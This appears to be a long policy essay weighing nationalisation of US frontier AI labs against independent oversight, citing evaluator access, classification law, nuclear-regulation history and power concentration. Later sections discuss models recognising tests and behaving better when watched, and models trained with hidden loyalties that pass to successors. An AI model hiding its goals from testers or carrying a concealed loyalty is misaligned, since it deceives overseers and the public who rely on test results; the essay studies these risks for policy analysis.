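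METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

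OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests pick up behaviour such as deception, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
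- METR is to search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

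Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

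Staff are another source of information, sometimes at personal risk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in handling information and didn't link the firings to METR. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the three were free to post their own accounts and publish a four-page letter warning that their dismissal was "chilling the open culture".

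### What a classified project would close

Some of these sources would remain. If a project sold a model, customers and researchers could still test it. Hospitals, companies and foreign governments could still notice an attack on their own systems, though they might struggle to trace it to a secret project. But outsiders would find it much harder to learn about most of what happens before release.

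| Source of information | Probable fate in a classified project |
|---|---|
| Published risk reports | Officials decide whether to release a summary |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators with clearances could stay, but would need permission to publish |
| Incident reports | Failures inside the project stay secret; outside victims can still speak |
| Lawsuits | Fewer claims are possible, and the state can withhold evidence |
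| Resignations and warnings | Staff can leave, but risk prosecution if they explain why in detail |
| Tests of released models | These continue |

Some secrecy has begun without a government takeover. The Cairo Review notes that the scheme under which labs show unreleased models to the government uses classified benchmarking. Outsiders therefore can't compare the results with the labs' own. The details behind the restriction on Fable 5 also remain classified or disputed, so the public can't judge whether officials were right.

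A national project would keep its research secret mainly by classifying it. President Obama's 2009 order set three levels of classification, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how badly a disclosure could damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't normally classify a private lab's research. Nationalising the lab would remove that limit. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which is stricter, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI, it could silence university researchers who had never worked for the project.

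To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance and a reason to see that particular document. Non-citizens generally can't get a clearance. An agency can withdraw a clearance, and courts rarely question the decision, so the agency has power over everybody whose job depends on one.

The public would learn little about a nationalised lab through the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives people a right to request records from federal agencies but not from private companies, so nationalisation could bring a lab under it for the first time. But its exemptions for classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations would cover nearly everything of interest about a frontier model. If the government ran the project through a contractor, as it did Los Alamos, many of the contractor's own records would fall outside the Act.

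Courts would learn less too. People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has excluded most harm that results from policy judgements. A suit like California's against OpenAI would therefore face an obstacle before anyone asked for evidence. If the suit went ahead, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case shows how officials can misuse the privilege. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later, and it described maintenance failures but contained very little about the secret equipment.

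Finally, disclosure can lead to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows sentences of up to ten years for giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it. Courts haven't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. A fired OpenAI researcher who writes a letter describing how well the company monitors its models risks a lawsuit and a damaged career, but a researcher fired from a classified project could be prosecuted for a similar letter.

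### The plutonium injections

The American atomic programme is an obvious example of what such rules do over time. In April 1945, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected 4.7 micrograms of plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker who was in hospital at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after a car accident. By 1947 they had injected 18 people. The doctors wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so they could set safe limits for workers. Almost none of the patients seem to have known they were being given plutonium.

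Secrecy had a real military purpose during the war, when even the word "plutonium" was classified. That purpose had weakened by 1947, when the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the programme. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, found that the commission kept the wartime experiments secret because of possible "adverse effects on public opinion" and "legal suits", even where nobody invoked national security.

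The commission also had rules that should have protected patients. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that human research required some expectation that it "may have therapeutic effect". The plutonium injections offered the patients no such benefit. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments suggests that this is why the report on the injections was so embarrassing. The public couldn't get the report until 1971, and then only by asking for it specifically, even though safety procedures for plutonium workers relied on its data.

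The rest came out very slowly:

- In 1976 a small newsletter, *Science Trends*, brought the experiments to public attention.
- In 1981 *Mother Jones* magazine used the Freedom of Information Act to investigate a related set of radiation studies at Oak Ridge.
- In 1986 a House subcommittee published a report called *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*.
- In November 1993, 48 years after the first injection, the journalist Eileen Welsome told the patients' stories in *The Albuquerque Tribune*.

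The government did not seriously open its files until then. The panel examined the period from 1944 to 1974 and delivered 23 findings and 18 recommendations in October 1995, according to the Department of Energy. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the panel's conclusion that the physical harm was probably smaller than the damage done by the initial secrecy and the later failure to be honest.

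State research on people isn't always secret. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that from about 1950 the US government seldom classified such research, though it still concealed some important facts. Abuse can also happen without secrecy. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and its doctors published papers about the study. But the study ended because Peter Buxtun, a former employee, could take his concerns to a reporter without breaking secrecy law.

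The managers of an AI project would have similar reasons to use a security rule to hide an embarrassment. If a model deceived its testers, a report on the incident would contain sensitive details of how the model worked, and it might also show that managers had ignored a warning. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify something merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but if the document also contains a real secret, they can honestly cite that as the reason for classifying it.

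### Raising the alarm from inside

Employees of a classified project could still report problems through official channels. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress.

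The best-known test of this procedure came in 2019, with a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress until about three weeks after the deadline. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the intelligence committees it existed. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. The procedure worked, but only after a delay and only because one official insisted.

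*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them, with a representative who speaks for employees to keep them anonymous. Existing law protects some contractors' staff who disclose evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". The paper suggests extending this protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

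The change matters because safety researchers seldom have proof of a specific danger. A typical concern might be that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, and has a one-in-ten chance of behaving differently later. An official could correctly call that speculation, but the people running a project would still badly need to hear it.

Good internal channels can also be faster than anything private labs have. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in its first year it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI did not learn of its agent's June break-in in Australia until August. A well-run national project might tell the president about such an incident within an hour but keep it from the public for several decades.

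### What official overseers could see

The present system is easy to overrate, because evaluators are in the labs by invitation and no federal law requires the labs to keep inviting them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, arguing that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that there are too few of them, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published findings that complicated Anthropic's public account. That answer now looks too strong, although the point about revocable access still holds.

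A state project would answer to people with legal powers. Inspectors general have a right to their agency's records, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas and cut off funding. With the right clearances, they could read the material Anthropic redacted and the Slack messages OpenAI withholds. A national project could be much more open to these few people than any lab is today.

Their access has exceptions. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, as long as Congress gets an explanation. For the most sensitive military programmes, the Pentagon may inform only the leaders of the defence committees. Presidents can also replace the inspectors. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

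Congress has also deferred to secret projects before. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wasteful war spending, began asking about a huge construction site in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. The site was making plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Most members of Congress voted for nearly $2 billion of spending without knowing what it was for.

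After the war Congress gave itself much stronger powers through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which from 1946 had expert staff and a legal right to full and current information about the programme. But the committee was also the programme's main champion, and the public did not learn of the plutonium injections from it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

### Whether they would understand it

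Understanding a frontier project's records takes skills that few government overseers have. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with roughly 140 full-time staff, until it closed the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, now has a science and technology team, but its work ranges from vaccines to quantum computing. Inspectors general mostly employ auditors, lawyers and investigators. To hire AI experts, they would have to compete, on federal salaries, with the project they were supposed to check.

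METR's specialists spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and access to the people who produced it, and they still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A committee aide with a top-secret clearance and a few briefings a year would mostly have to accept the project's interpretation.

Overseers could use AI to read the records, as METR did with free usage from Anthropic. But if the project owned the only frontier models, overseers would be using the project's own models to help investigate it. That would be a poor arrangement if they suspected a model of hiding something.

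These problems could be fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has thousands of staff and keeps resident inspectors at power plants, so the state can build technical oversight. But this took time, and until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national AI project to have its own specialised auditors, in addition to the usual government oversight, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. These teams would need to exist before the takeover to be of much use in the first year after it.

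Merging the labs would make oversight harder, even for experts. Forethought points out that a single project leaves fewer people outside it with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. Separate labs also let evaluators compare results across developers. Using Anthropic's own version of a general capability index, METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4-fold. That gap gave METR reason to ask whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or whether its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Inspectors at the country's only frontier project could see all its results, but the closest comparison available to them might be a Chinese model.

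## False assurance: when official control is mistaken for safety

False assurance is confidence that a risk is handled because an authority is in charge, when the risk has not fallen enough to justify that confidence. A nationalised AI project could create false assurance even if it published all its test results. The results might show only that a model had passed the tests its managers knew how to run, but many people would hear that the government had approved the model and conclude that it was safe. Secrecy would make this mistake harder to correct.

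Something similar happens with flood protection. After a government builds a levee, people build houses behind it because they think the land is now safe. The levee stops ordinary floods, but a flood high enough to go over it does far more damage than it would have done to empty fields. Geographers call this the levee effect, and it happens even though anyone can look up how high the levee is.

The argument that nationalising the AI labs would have a similar effect goes like this:

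1. A takeover changes who is in charge of the systems, but it doesn't teach anybody how to control them.
2. The public and legislators relax anyway, because they think the government has dealt with the problem.
3. The government now runs the project as well as judging its safety, so it judges more leniently.
4. People end up more confident than they should be, and demand fewer safeguards than they would if they knew the real risk.

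Changing who owns a lab clearly doesn't solve the technical problem, because Anthropic's researchers would still have no plan for aligning superintelligence after becoming federal employees. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

Whether people would relax is much less certain, because Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Legislators are more likely to turn to other issues. Members of Congress who had just voted to spend trillions of dollars on a takeover would have a strong reason to say it had worked, and little interest in another AI safety bill the following year.

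### How a lenient judge changes the risk

Suppose that 20% of new AI systems are unsafe, and that whoever judges them approves 95% of the safe ones. An independent judge also lets through 30% of the unsafe systems by mistake. An operator judging its own work lets through 70%, because it wants to use what it has built. For every 1,000 systems, the results are:

| | Independent judge | Operator judging itself |
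|---|---|---|
| Safe systems approved | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe systems approved | 60 | 140 |
| All systems approved | 820 | 900 |
| Share of approved systems that are unsafe | 7% | 16% |

People who think an independent judge approved a system, when in fact the operator did, believe it has a 7% chance of being unsafe when the true figure is 16%. This false assurance matters if, for example, legislators would insist on a second review for any risk above 10%. They couldn't easily spot the problem from the approval rate, because a project that approves 90% of its systems might just be building safer ones.

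A takeover could lead to safer systems. If ending the domestic race cut the share of unsafe systems from 20% to just under 10%, only 7% of approved systems would be unsafe, even with the lenient judge. People's confidence would then be justified, although they would be wrong about the reason.

### Public and private safety records

No government has run a frontier lab, but governments run many power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the same safety laws as private owners. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how well public and private owners in the United States obey those laws. They used air pollution records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and drinking water records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for differences such as past violations, facility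 size, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results properly | 29% more |
| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely |
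| Any penalty after an air violation | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

Konisky and Teodoro had predicted this pattern. A private company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. Fining a public agency takes money from the public the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the agency. They note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Public agencies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, it got an exemption from Congress.

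A national AI project would probably be even harder to punish, since it would be the only one of its kind and its managers could appeal to national security. But the study is only modest evidence about such a project. The difference in air violations is about one percentage point, and it was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. A project with hundreds of billions of dollars would not have the same budget problems as a town that can't afford new pipes.

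Other studies partly disagree. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that public and private water systems obey the rules about equally well, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that these results match their own after accounting for differences in method. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises a study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of water pollution from 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Municipal sewage plants released illegal amounts of pollution more often than private facilities, but other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, did so less often. After a penalty, government facilities committed fewer violations, while private ones showed no significant change.

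So public ownership doesn't reliably make an operator safer or more dangerous. The Kansas result is encouraging for anyone who wants a national AI project, because it suggests that public managers respond when an outside regulator punishes them. But a regulator may not be willing to punish a project that the president has declared essential.

Nuclear power offers a test of whether the profit motive makes operators careless. After states deregulated their electricity markets around 2000, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent producers. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, while the new owners had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others, to remove trends that affected every plant. The sold reactors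 had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and lower radiation exposure for workers, and they produced more electricity.

Hausman suggests that the new owners became more careful because a shutdown after an accident would cost them a lot of profit. She adds that this works only with a strong regulator who can close an unsafe plant, and that nobody can use small incidents to measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. The improvement may also be smaller than she thought. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems in the data and methods of research on unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded.

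Even then, the sales don't seem to have made the reactors more dangerous. But private investors already owned most of the utilities that sold, so this was not a comparison of state and private ownership. It is better evidence that companies seeking profit can run a dangerous technology fairly safely if somebody else has the power to stop them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's double role

Some people have proposed the US Atomic Energy Commission as a model for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private companies operating it. An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop rejects the idea because the commission put nuclear weapons ahead of cheap electricity. The commission's record as a safety regulator is probably a better reason to doubt the model.

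Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the US nuclear programme. A 1954 law allowed commercial nuclear power and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to the *History* published by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials tried to protect the public without imposing rules so strict that they would hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said that the rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

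The conflict was clearest over emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, the emergency water did not reach the core as it was meant to. The commission could have stopped to investigate, but that might have delayed licences and alarmed the public. Instead it hurried out interim standards in June 1971. The public hearings that followed revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the standards.

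This happened even though the standards were public. People who trusted them were relying on an agency with a strong interest in finding the reactors safe. In 1971 Alfred Kahn, who later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, wrote that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance is under "never completely escapable pressure" to protect the companies in it (quoted by the R Street Institute). The managers of a nationalised lab would feel this pressure more directly, because the project's failures would be their own.

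By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs. On 11 October that year, President Ford signed the law that split the commission, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the agency that took over research and development later became part of the Department of Energy. Separation did not guarantee safety, since the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island, happened four years later under NRC regulation.

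The split also left the government judging safety at most of its own nuclear sites. The Energy Department and its predecessors have regulated safety at their own facilities since 1946, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Department of Energy* (2002). The department's leaders promised in 1993 to accept outside regulation of worker safety, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998). But by 2002 officials described their position on outside regulation as "neutral".

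In 2008 contractors were running more than 200 Department of Energy nuclear facilities where an accident could have serious consequences. At least 31 facilities had been violating nuclear safety requirements for long periods, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) recommended that the department give its one independent safety office more resources, more presence at the sites and stronger enforcement, and suggested that Congress consider bringing in an outside regulator if the department didn't act. The department then made enough changes for GAO to close all its recommendations, so self-regulation can improve when outsiders threaten to end it.

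Disputes over outside checks continued despite the improvement. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the department had issued an order restricting what an outside safety board could see, even though the board's founding law contained no such restrictions.

The double role has recently grown again. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental commercial reactors and aim to have them running by 4 July 2026. The department therefore had to meet the deadline and also judge whether the reactors were safe. In *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the department's safety and security orders, about two-thirds of the total. They reduced over 500 pages on security to 23 and dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation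 as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can.

Some of these cuts may have been sensible. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, told Brumfiel that the radiation principle was worth reconsidering, though she wanted the public to be able to discuss the changes. The department said safety was its top priority. But a team that reported directly to the energy secretary was helping each company get through the review quickly, which made it harder for reviewers to say no.

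In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a rule that lets companies cite an earlier approval from the Energy Department or the Pentagon when they apply for a commercial licence. Under the president's order behind the rule, the NRC should look only at risks the other department has not already addressed. This saves time if the first review was good, but if it wasn't, customers may assume from the NRC licence that an independent regulator checked the whole design, when much of the judgement came from a department trying to meet a deadline. A national AI project could have the same problem if its official regulator relied on the project's own tests.

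### What safety tests can and can't show

Even a strict, independent judge has to rely on tests, and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test tasks without doing anything dangerous. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.3%. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could fail about 3,000 times a day.

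That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests. It might not if it can detect when someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record to find out how it classified the record.

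Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. All three companies have since released more capable models.

The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about this unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues also note that the error could go either way, since a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

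Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also looked at changes in behaviour. Of 37 openly available models, 24 recognised tests better than chance, though none did as well as people. Some were mostly recognising the format of test questions. When the researchers mixed up the formats, so that real requests sometimes looked like tests, several of the better models fell to roughly chance.

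The effects on safety were real but inconsistent. On average, 35 models complied with 18% of harmful requests in their original form. Telling the models that a grader would assess their answers cut this to 13%, which suggests that obvious tests can make a model look safer than it is. But telling them the situation was real cut it to 12%. Nayan and colleagues call test results an "optimistic upper bound" on safety, which seems too strong for these figures. It is safer to conclude that small changes in how a test describes the situation can change the result by several percentage points.

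*SayDo* (2026), a set of tests for models that control robots, found similarly mixed results. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because the model may have been more suspicious of obviously dangerous tasks. Across all the models, awareness of testing had no systematic effect. One model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

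For now, evaluation awareness makes test results harder to interpret but not useless. It could do much more harm if a capable model hid its goals. In the earlier example, the independent judge caught 70% of unsafe systems. If half of those recognised the test and behaved well until release, the judge would approve 65% of unsafe systems instead of 30%. An approved system would then be unsafe 15% of the time, almost as often as when the operator judges itself.

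Government ownership wouldn't fix this. A national project could pay for better tests, and its staff could examine a model's training as well as its behaviour, but a company could do both too. If neither has a reliable way to tell a safe model from one that is hiding something, government approval would make people more confident in a model without giving them much more evidence that it is safe.

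### Private labs judge themselves too

Supporters of a takeover can reply that AI companies already judge their own systems and make money by releasing them. OpenAI managers reportedly told worried staff that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. Federal rules have never done much to counter this conflict of interest. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even while President Biden's 2023 order was in force, companies had to report their safety test results but didn't have to run any particular tests.

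A good objection to the claim that a takeover would make safety judgements worse is that the independent judge in the example doesn't exist for AI today, so it isn't the right comparison. Suppose instead that a company under commercial pressure approves 80% of unsafe systems. With the other numbers unchanged, 17.4% of approved systems would be unsafe. A national project that approved 70% of unsafe systems would reduce this slightly, to 15.6%.

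But the reply doesn't remove the danger of false assurance. People know that companies want to make money, and few take the labs' promises at face value. If they believed the risk was about 17% before the takeover and 7% after, their estimate of the risk would fall by about ten percentage points while the actual risk fell by less than two. As people worried less, some of the pressure for better safeguards would probably disappear.

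A takeover would also make it harder to establish independent oversight later. While the labs are private, Congress can create a regulator with the power to close them, and states can pass their own safety laws and sue. After a takeover, states generally couldn't regulate the project without Congress's permission, and a federal regulator would have to punish another part of the federal government. In a 1977 essay that Konisky and Teodoro cite, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested that this problem might be unavoidable, and concluded that people who want more public regulation may have to leave the daily running of an industry in private hands.

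This argument works only if the government then regulates the private owners. The nuclear companies Hausman studied had a financial reason to be careful because the NRC could shut their plants. AI labs have the profit motive but no equivalent regulator, since as of December 2026, no federal law requires them to pass an independent safety test before releasing a model.

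## Concentration of power in a single state project

A government that ran the country's only frontier lab might release an unsafe model by mistake. It might also deliberately use a model against its own citizens, even if the model worked as intended. Better alignment research wouldn't prevent such misuse, because a model that follows every order would also follow bad ones.

Power becomes concentrated when capability and control shift to so few people that others can no longer check them. A state project would put the country's best models, most of the compute used to develop them, and the coercive powers of the state under one chain of command. The US government can already tax people, search their homes and imprison them, but it has to get frontier AI from companies, which sometimes refuse.

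### Three ways a merger would concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merged project would have more resources than any single lab and would not face competitive pressure. Rival labs have staff who can spot malpractice and a commercial reason to publicise it. Competition also gives each lab a reason to show that its models serve users and not just their developer. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. Anyone who disliked this could switch to ChatGPT or Claude the same day.

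Everyone outside the project would probably also get less access to advanced AI. Competing labs have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner and at lower prices, and a single project wouldn't have that incentive. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future systems far more useful than a chatbot, so a company, a city or an opposition party without them would be much weaker. This conflicts with the practical case for merging. Pooling all five labs' compute gained the most when the project had no customers, but then nobody outside the government would have a frontier model.

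People could still use open Chinese models, which were about seven months behind in early 2026. That gap is tolerable at the current pace of progress, but if AI made research inside the project ten times faster, seven months of work there would equal nearly six years at the current pace. However, restricting access also keeps dangerous models from terrorists and criminals.

Finally, a merger would bring AI development closer to the executive branch. Hadshar and Davidson expect labs to work closely with the government however many there are, but the president has limited time and attention, and the White House could follow one project closely more easily than five labs. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Close ties can also form without a merger. In 2025 Musk led the Trump administration's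 cost-cutting drive while he owned xAI.

Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how much a single state project would add to the concentration of power. They think the effect could be massive or fairly small, depending on how concentrated power would become without the project and how well the government designed it. They doubt that written rules could fully replace competition. A private lab that stops selling its best model loses customers to its competitors, but a state project without rivals would face no such loss if officials dropped a rule requiring it to share its models.

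### How AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to take power unlawfully. The group might overthrow a government, or its leader might already hold office and stop obeying the limits on their power. In the past, anyone who tried this needed help from many other people.

South Korea showed how much it matters whether soldiers willingly carry out orders. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. They didn't, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

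Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could remove this check:

- **Replacing people who might refuse.** A leader could use AI systems and military robots in place of soldiers and officials, and have developers make those systems loyal to the leader personally.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
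- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack, design weapons or influence opinion, while everyone else had only weaker ones.

All three are possible without a merger, but a merger would make some of them easier:

| Route | With several private labs | What a merger would change |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people who might refuse | An army could buy the systems from any willing supplier | No outside supplier could refuse or set conditions |
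| Hidden loyalties | Executives, employees or foreign spies could install them | Fewer outside experts could find them, and the whole government would use the same models |
| Exclusive access | A lab could keep its best model to itself, but rivals might soon match it | No domestic rival could catch up, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell |

A merger would affect exclusive access most, because competition is the main reason labs sell their strongest models. It would affect the replacement of people least, because governments will probably automate parts of their armed forces whoever owns the labs. Whether those systems obey the law or one leader depends mostly on the requirements the government sets.

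Hidden loyalties are harder to judge. Hadshar and Davidson think they would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project, but conspirators would have more opportunities to install them if there were five labs. Suppose each lab, or a single state project, has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty, and outsiders would detect 60% of hidden loyalties in separate labs but only 20% in a state project. The chance that at least one of the five labs has an undetected loyalty is then 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 4% for the state project.

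The merger makes a hidden loyalty less likely overall, but a loyalty hidden in the state project would affect all of the country's frontier AI. If the five labs stay separate and the attempts to install a loyalty are independent, the chance of an undetected loyalty in three or more labs is only about 1 in 13,000. The merger therefore makes a nationwide loyalty far more likely. The attempts would not be independent if a president pressured every lab to install the same loyalty, but so many people would have to know about it that somebody would probably talk.

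### The case for taking power from the labs' owners

People who want public ownership reply that power over AI is already concentrated, in company heads whom nobody elected. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made this argument from the left in his newsletter in November 2025. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* starts from the industry's own claims:

1. AI executives say their technology is vital to national security, and Sam Altman has compared it to the atomic bomb.
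2. If they are right, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires.
3. Only the state has comparable power.
4. Socialists should therefore use the state, and particularly the Defense Production Act, to take control of the industry.

In an October 2026 column, Ackerman added that OpenAI's board once fired Altman for not being "consistently candid", and that the public can't see inside the labs. He also attacked a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block a model expected to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a company could still face lawsuits over a single death. But it is reasonable to object to a company helping to decide how much harm the public must risk before the government can intervene.

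Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. He replied in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), that the owners should get nothing, and called the matter "a sovereignty question". The Constitution's requirement of just compensation is an obstacle to this, but his point about who should hold power doesn't depend on what the owners are paid.

Frontier AI is already a concentrated industry by the measure American antitrust officials use. They square each company's percentage share of a market, add up the results, and call the market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. If the five largest American developers were the whole market, their shares of compute would give a total of about 2,200, roughly what four or five companies of equal size would give. Merging all five would raise the total to 10,000, the maximum.

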